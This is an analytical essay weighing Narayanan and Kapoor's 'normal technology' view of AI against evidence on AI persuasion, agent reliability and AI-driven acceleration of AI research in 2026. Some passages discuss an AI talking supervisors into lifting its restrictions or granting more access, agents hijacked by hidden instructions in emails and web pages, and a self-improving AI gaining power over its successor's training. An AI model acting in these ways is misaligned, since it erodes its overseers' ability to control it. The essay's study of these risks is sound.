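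A defender could use the "against self-interest" condition to excuse any failure of the prediction, by saying that whoever the AI persuaded must have wanted to do what it suggested. To prevent this, researchers could define an act against self-interest as one that the person would regret once she knew the facts and had time to think. They could then give each participant a secret code and promise her a week's pay for keeping it. An AI and a team of experienced salespeople would try to talk different participants into revealing their codes. The researchers could pay everyone in full afterwards, so nobody would lose money. If the AI obtained far more codes than the team, the prediction would have failed.

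Until someone runs a test like this, the prediction as worded remains undecided. A broader claim, that AI can't out-persuade human experts at all, has failed for text conversations.

Narayanan and Kapoor write that AI will be much easier to control "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern". So if the prediction failed, control would become harder but not impossible. The greatest risk would be where one employee can grant an AI more access. A company could require two people to agree, or impose a one-day wait. It could also limit the messages an AI sends to its supervisors, since AI lost its lead in the experiments when it had to write briefly and slowly. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that a capable system need not become a powerful one.

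But even if the prediction holds, control over AI could still be at risk. An AI seeking more access might not need to make a supervisor act against her own interests. It could convince her that a restriction is unnecessary and that removing it would help both her and the company. That would be a change of opinion, and AI was better than the debaters at changing opinions. The participants were also mostly unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Limiting the prediction to cases where people act against their own interests makes it easier to defend, but it then gives less support to the argument about control.

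### An assistant that works out of the box

Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine that a fairly general-purpose personal assistant appeared in 2025 or 2026. It would work out of the box, send emails, book flights and be good enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan replied, "That would definitely be a big shift." He said that when OpenAI released GPT-4, everyone had expected such agents within a week. They had since learned about several barriers, including unreliability, cost, poor understanding of context and prompt injection, in which an agent obeys instructions that someone has hidden in a web page or an email. If developers overcame all these barriers in one or two years, "even for one application", he said, it would "significantly change my evaluation".

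The general assistant was thus Cotra's example. Narayanan's own condition was easier to meet, since one application would be enough. Earlier in the interview, he had accepted an even easier one. He said an agent reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding would be "super convincing" even if it were too slow and expensive to sell, because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.

Web agents that could shop already existed when Cotra and Narayanan spoke, so the test is whether such agents work well enough. Rabanser and colleagues' reliability tests, which predate the latest models, suggest that they don't. So does Narayanan and Kapoor's September judgment that agent security is unsolved. But both come at least partly from the people whose view is being tested. Cotra's period ends in December 2026 and Narayanan's in April 2027, so this test is also undecided, though the evidence so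 far favours Narayanan.

Coding would count as the "one application" only if agents could safely release their work without review, even though developers already hand them whole tasks. Narayanan gave a reasonable basis for this condition when he told Cotra that the consequences of errors explain much of where agents work and where they don't. People can review code before anyone uses it, but an agent that emails the wrong client or buys the wrong ticket has already made the mistake.

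The phrase "you'd want to use it" can be interpreted most loosely, and it makes Narayanan the judge. Researchers could replace it with a trial in which an ordinary commercial assistant handles 1,000 emails, bookings and purchases for people who have done no special setup. Some of the emails and web pages would contain hidden malicious instructions. The assistant would pass if it made at most as many serious mistakes as a competent human assistant.

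If an assistant passed in time, the result would count most against Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow innovation. Their causal account would still stand, since Narayanan told Cotra that a long delay between capability and reliability was likely but "not logically required". The effect on control would depend on how the assistant succeeded. If it could resist hidden instructions, that would be good news, because developers would have solved a serious security problem for agents.

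It would be much worse for control if millions of people gave an assistant access to their email and bank accounts while it was still easy to hijack. Cotra's description would fit, because people would want to use the assistant even though the barriers Narayanan listed remained. People would also be handing over power before the system had been shown to be trustworthy, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations not to do.

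## Whether AI that speeds up AI research would refute the view

The AI 2027 forecast depends on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say they barely discuss it because their view doesn't depend on whether it happens. They think it would leave the external limits in place. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if somebody achieves recursive self-improvement.

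### Whether the statements fit together

The statements are compatible. A reader might be 90% confident in the normal technology view if AI never improves itself in this way, and 75% confident if it does. She would hold the view either way, so self-improvement isn't a crux for her, but she can still agree with the footnote.

The footnote conflicts with advice elsewhere in the guide that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more skeptical of the view. If the reader gives recursive self-improvement a 20% chance, her overall confidence is 0.2 × 75% + 0.8 × 90% = 87%. If news from a laboratory raises that chance to 60%, her confidence falls to 81%. The advice is sound for an ordinary release, but a breakthrough in automating AI research should make her slightly more skeptical.

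How much more depends on a number that Narayanan and Kapoor don't give. If her confidence would fall to 20% instead of 75%, self-improvement would be a crux after all. They also don't explain the concession. They write in the same guide that the AI community is "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement, so they may only mean that they would have misjudged the research, which would have little bearing on hospitals or courts. Or they may mean that a far more capable system would put more pressure on the barriers outside the laboratory, which would directly affect their causal account.

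It is also unclear what would count as achieving recursive self-improvement. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that the loosest definition only requires a technology to contribute to its own improvement, as almost every technology does. AI met that condition long before the footnote. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) uses the term only for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning progress that keeps speeding up even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stay fixed. Full automation wouldn't guarantee this, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

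### The forecast of gradual automation

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor separately forecast that automation will probably take over AI development gradually, without a single moment at which self-improvement arrives. This forecast belongs to the protective belt because they argue that AI's effects will be slow however fast its methods improve.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect herding among researchers to slow progress in AI methods. The transformer has dominated the field for most of a decade despite well-known limitations, which may be an example of what Chu and Evans found in large fields. Narayanan and Kapoor also point to hardware and cost. Neural networks became practical only once adequate graphics chips were available, and cost still limits newer methods that let a model compute for longer before it answers. Companies have also begun to share less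 of their research.

Automated researchers could reduce herding or worsen it. If new ideas struggle in large fields because nobody can read everything, AI agents should help, since they can read far more than a person. A company could also assign a hundred agents to an unfashionable idea without risking anybody's career. But because the agents learned from the existing literature, they may favor its standard approaches. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents produce a research paper on their own. Three failed, and one recurring problem was a bias toward whatever was standard in the training data.

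The hardware limit is firmer. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that better algorithms have mostly helped models trained with the most computing power. They illustrate an extreme case with the formula *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *C* is capability, *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the computing power used in training. If *T* is 10, raising *A* from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising *A* to 1,000 still leaves it at 100. In that case, agents could keep inventing better algorithms without any further gain until the company obtained more chips. Data centres also need permission and electricity, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

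The AI Futures Project accepts that AI research might become resistant to new ideas, but its main reply is that progress can be "gradual", in the sense of continuous, and still be very fast. Its own forecast contains no discontinuity. The team points out that the face of Mount Everest is continuous too, but nobody would want to ski down it. A laboratory that made one year's worth of progress this year, and then twice as much each year as the year before, would make 31 years' worth in five years without a sudden jump.

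Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast as worded therefore doesn't exclude AI 2027. To do so, it would have to specify a rate. One possible limit is a tripling by 2029 of the growth rate of effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Few people would call that change gradual. In a 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, experts gave it a median 20% chance, and superforecasters gave it 8%.

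### Laboratories as adopters

The AI Futures Project's argument for fast effects runs as follows:

1. AI laboratories adopt their newest models quickly, because they are skilled at using AI and face little regulation.
2. The models speed up AI research, and the better models that result speed it up further.
3. Within a fairly short time, the laboratories have systems far more capable than people.
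4. The laboratories use these systems to overcome barriers elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.
5. AI then spreads quickly through the parts of the economy where it had been slow.

Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that AI laboratories adopt AI quickly, because most of the barriers they describe in medicine and law are weak in these laboratories. An agent that ruins an experiment usually wastes only computing time, no licensing board has to approve it, and the people who use it are the ones who built it. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported that internal coding agents' share of its research computing power grew 100-fold in six months.

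Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will speed up research as much as the AI 2027 team expects, but they say their argument would survive if it did. They have to reject the inference that very capable systems in a laboratory would remove barriers elsewhere. Here they again rely on the distinction between capability and power. The AI Futures Project supports the inference mainly by observing that officials already use AI. In one survey, 51% of government employees used it daily or several times a week. But an official who uses a chatbot to tidy a memo doesn't give the chatbot or the company that made it any influence over drug regulation.

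The argument is more plausible for some barriers than for others. A laboratory with an extremely valuable product could lobby to change a rule, even without a superhumanly persuasive AI, but lobbying couldn't speed up a drug trial that depends on how fast a tumour grows. If rules and habits cause most of the delay, the AI 2027 team could be right about the later steps, but a superintelligence could do much less to shorten delays that come mostly from experiments that take years to run.

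Laboratories could also succeed in speeding up AI research without much else changing. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Dean Ball describes a scenario in which automated research greatly speeds up progress in AI capabilities, but most of the public and policymakers hardly notice, at least at first. He calls this "AI as a normal exponentially self-improving technology".

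### What the laboratories measured themselves

The companies' own figures rose steeply in 2026. Anthropic says its Claude models write more than 80% of the code that goes into its products, and that its engineers ship about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The Decoder, a technology news site, says the real productivity gain is unclear. Developers on GitHub have also increased their code output far more than their finished releases, which is another reason to be cautious about equating more code with higher productivity.

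Anthropic also publishes an R&D Automation Index, and in September it reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Also in September, OpenAI claimed in a post about its use of coding agents that it had built an "automated research intern" (discussed in Willison, 2026). OpenAI uses the term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

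In one test, Anthropic gave nine Claude agents an AI safety problem and let them propose ideas, run experiments and share results. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000. Two human researchers closed 23% of it in a week. Unlike much research, though, the task had a score, so the agents could tell after each experiment whether they had made progress.

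### Two rejected papers

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research questions that have no score to measure success. They took the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and separate funds for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers.

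The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments without help. This surprised the researchers' colleagues, nearly all of whom had predicted that the agents would hit errors they couldn't fix. But the reviewers firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, the agents added caveats and carried on. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, failed in much the same ways when it tried one of the questions.

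This is good evidence that judgment was a bottleneck for those models, but two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledge in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that they are known for a position in this debate. They partly addressed this concern by recruiting collaborators with other views and releasing the reviews.

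The weakness may not last, because the AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human ones, and developers might be able to train agents against such criticism. Kirgis and colleagues mention this possibility but can't tell how discerning the AI reviewers were, because both papers deserved rejection. They also don't know how much of the progress at the leading laboratories requires open-ended research. Narayanan and Kapoor believe progress on tasks with a clear score can make AI more efficient but won't lead to broad self-improvement or explosive progress.

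### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the feedback would have to be. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and multiply three quantities:

- *The return to research.* The efficiency of algorithms and the effort that goes into research have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio of their growth rates is about 1.
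- *The effect of better algorithms on capability.* Making training about 2.7 times as efficient adds roughly 6.5 points to the index.
- *The effect of capability on research.* This is the proportional increase in research effort, *r*, from one more point on the index. Nobody has measured it well.

Progress keeps accelerating on its own if 1 × 6.5 × *r* is greater than 1, so *r* must exceed about 0.15. This means that a model one point better than the last would have to make the laboratory's research more than about 15% more productive.

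To estimate the actual figure, the researchers compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that a Claude model had made them four times as productive. That works out to ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point, which is below the threshold even though the engineers probably overestimated their gain. But the figure is an average over more than a year, and the researchers think the effect is growing, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

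They also separate narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from the broad ones that most of the economy needs. AI needs only the narrow ones to speed up AI research. That research could therefore accelerate while AI became more useful to a hospital administrator no faster than before.

### METR's report from inside Anthropic

Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one year. In its August 2026 risk report, it said it didn't believe its models had reached that threshold. It then invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to examine the claim. METR spent 11 weeks studying confidential data and interviewing staff, and published its findings on 5 November.

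METR found that Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's estimate that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Its range for the overall pace, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier one, extends well to either side of Anthropic's threshold of a doubling. The report therefore doesn't plainly contradict the company's August claim of "no sustained doubling", but it makes that claim much harder to defend.

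The report has important limits because it covers one company and because benchmarks mostly measure tasks that are easy to score. Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate from the public version, so readers have to trust METR's judgment. METR also said that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

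Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* If they were right, and if this explained the whole 1.9-fold increase, Amdahl's law (a formula for bottlenecks) implies that AI was speeding up about 52% of the work. Even if AI did that share instantly, the pace would rise only to about 2.1 times the old one. But AI could take over more of the work, and METR saw no significant bottleneck that would slow progress over the next year.

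Narayanan and Kapoor can accommodate much of this. They predicted in their newsletter that near-term progress would be quick wherever success is easy to verify. People also still direct the research. But their statement that the field was "nowhere close" to recursive self-improvement looks much weaker than it did in September 2025. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' tests lacked open-ended judgment, and that lack didn't prevent Anthropic from nearly doubling its pace, though Anthropic's internal models are newer than the one tested.

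In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that this is several months ahead of AI 2027's timeline and that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. That is a success for the first part of the AI 2027 forecast. But the two sides mainly disagree about whether people outside the laboratory adopt AI faster as a result, and METR did not study that.

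### Which results would reach the central claim

The table separates results that would refute only a forecast about methods from those that would bear on how AI comes to affect society.

| Possible result | What it would count against |
|---|---|
| Experts accept agents' papers on open-ended questions | The belief that poor judgment holds back automated research |
| The growth of effective compute triples by 2029 | The forecast of gradual automation |
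| Progress keeps accelerating with the same staff and chips | The same forecast, and some confidence in the whole view, as the footnote concedes |
| Laboratories speed up greatly, but regulated sectors adopt AI no faster for several years | The AI 2027 team's claim that very capable systems overcome outside barriers |
| Laboratories speed up greatly, and within two or three years most hospitals and banks use AI unsupervised for dangerous tasks | Narayanan and Kapoor's central claim |

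For the last result to count fully, researchers would have to show that the new systems had overcome the barriers, because a legislature might have relaxed the rules beforehand for its own reasons. They could compare how long regulators, insurers and hospitals took to approve AI products before and after the laboratories sped up, and investigate what had changed. If the new systems were so dependable that they passed the usual checks in months, the outside limits would have been much weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor thought, but institutions would still have done their job. If the systems or their owners had got the checks removed, the case for control would be weaker too.

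A defender could answer that self-improvement was the "discontinuity" Narayanan allowed for in July 2026, and that the framework therefore no longer applied. That would be an ad hoc revision unless the defender had said beforehand which laboratory result would suspend the framework.

AI that speeds up AI research could weaken the safety argument even if it is never adopted outside the laboratories. An AI that designs its successor has access to computing power, code and the next model's training process. This access gives it considerable power in Narayanan and Kapoor's sense, and slow diffusion does not limit that power. Rodriguez points out that faster rounds also leave less time to check each model before it helps build the next. Laboratories could still restrict what such a system can change and require people to approve each new training run, but they would lose some of the speed they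 hope to gain by automating research.
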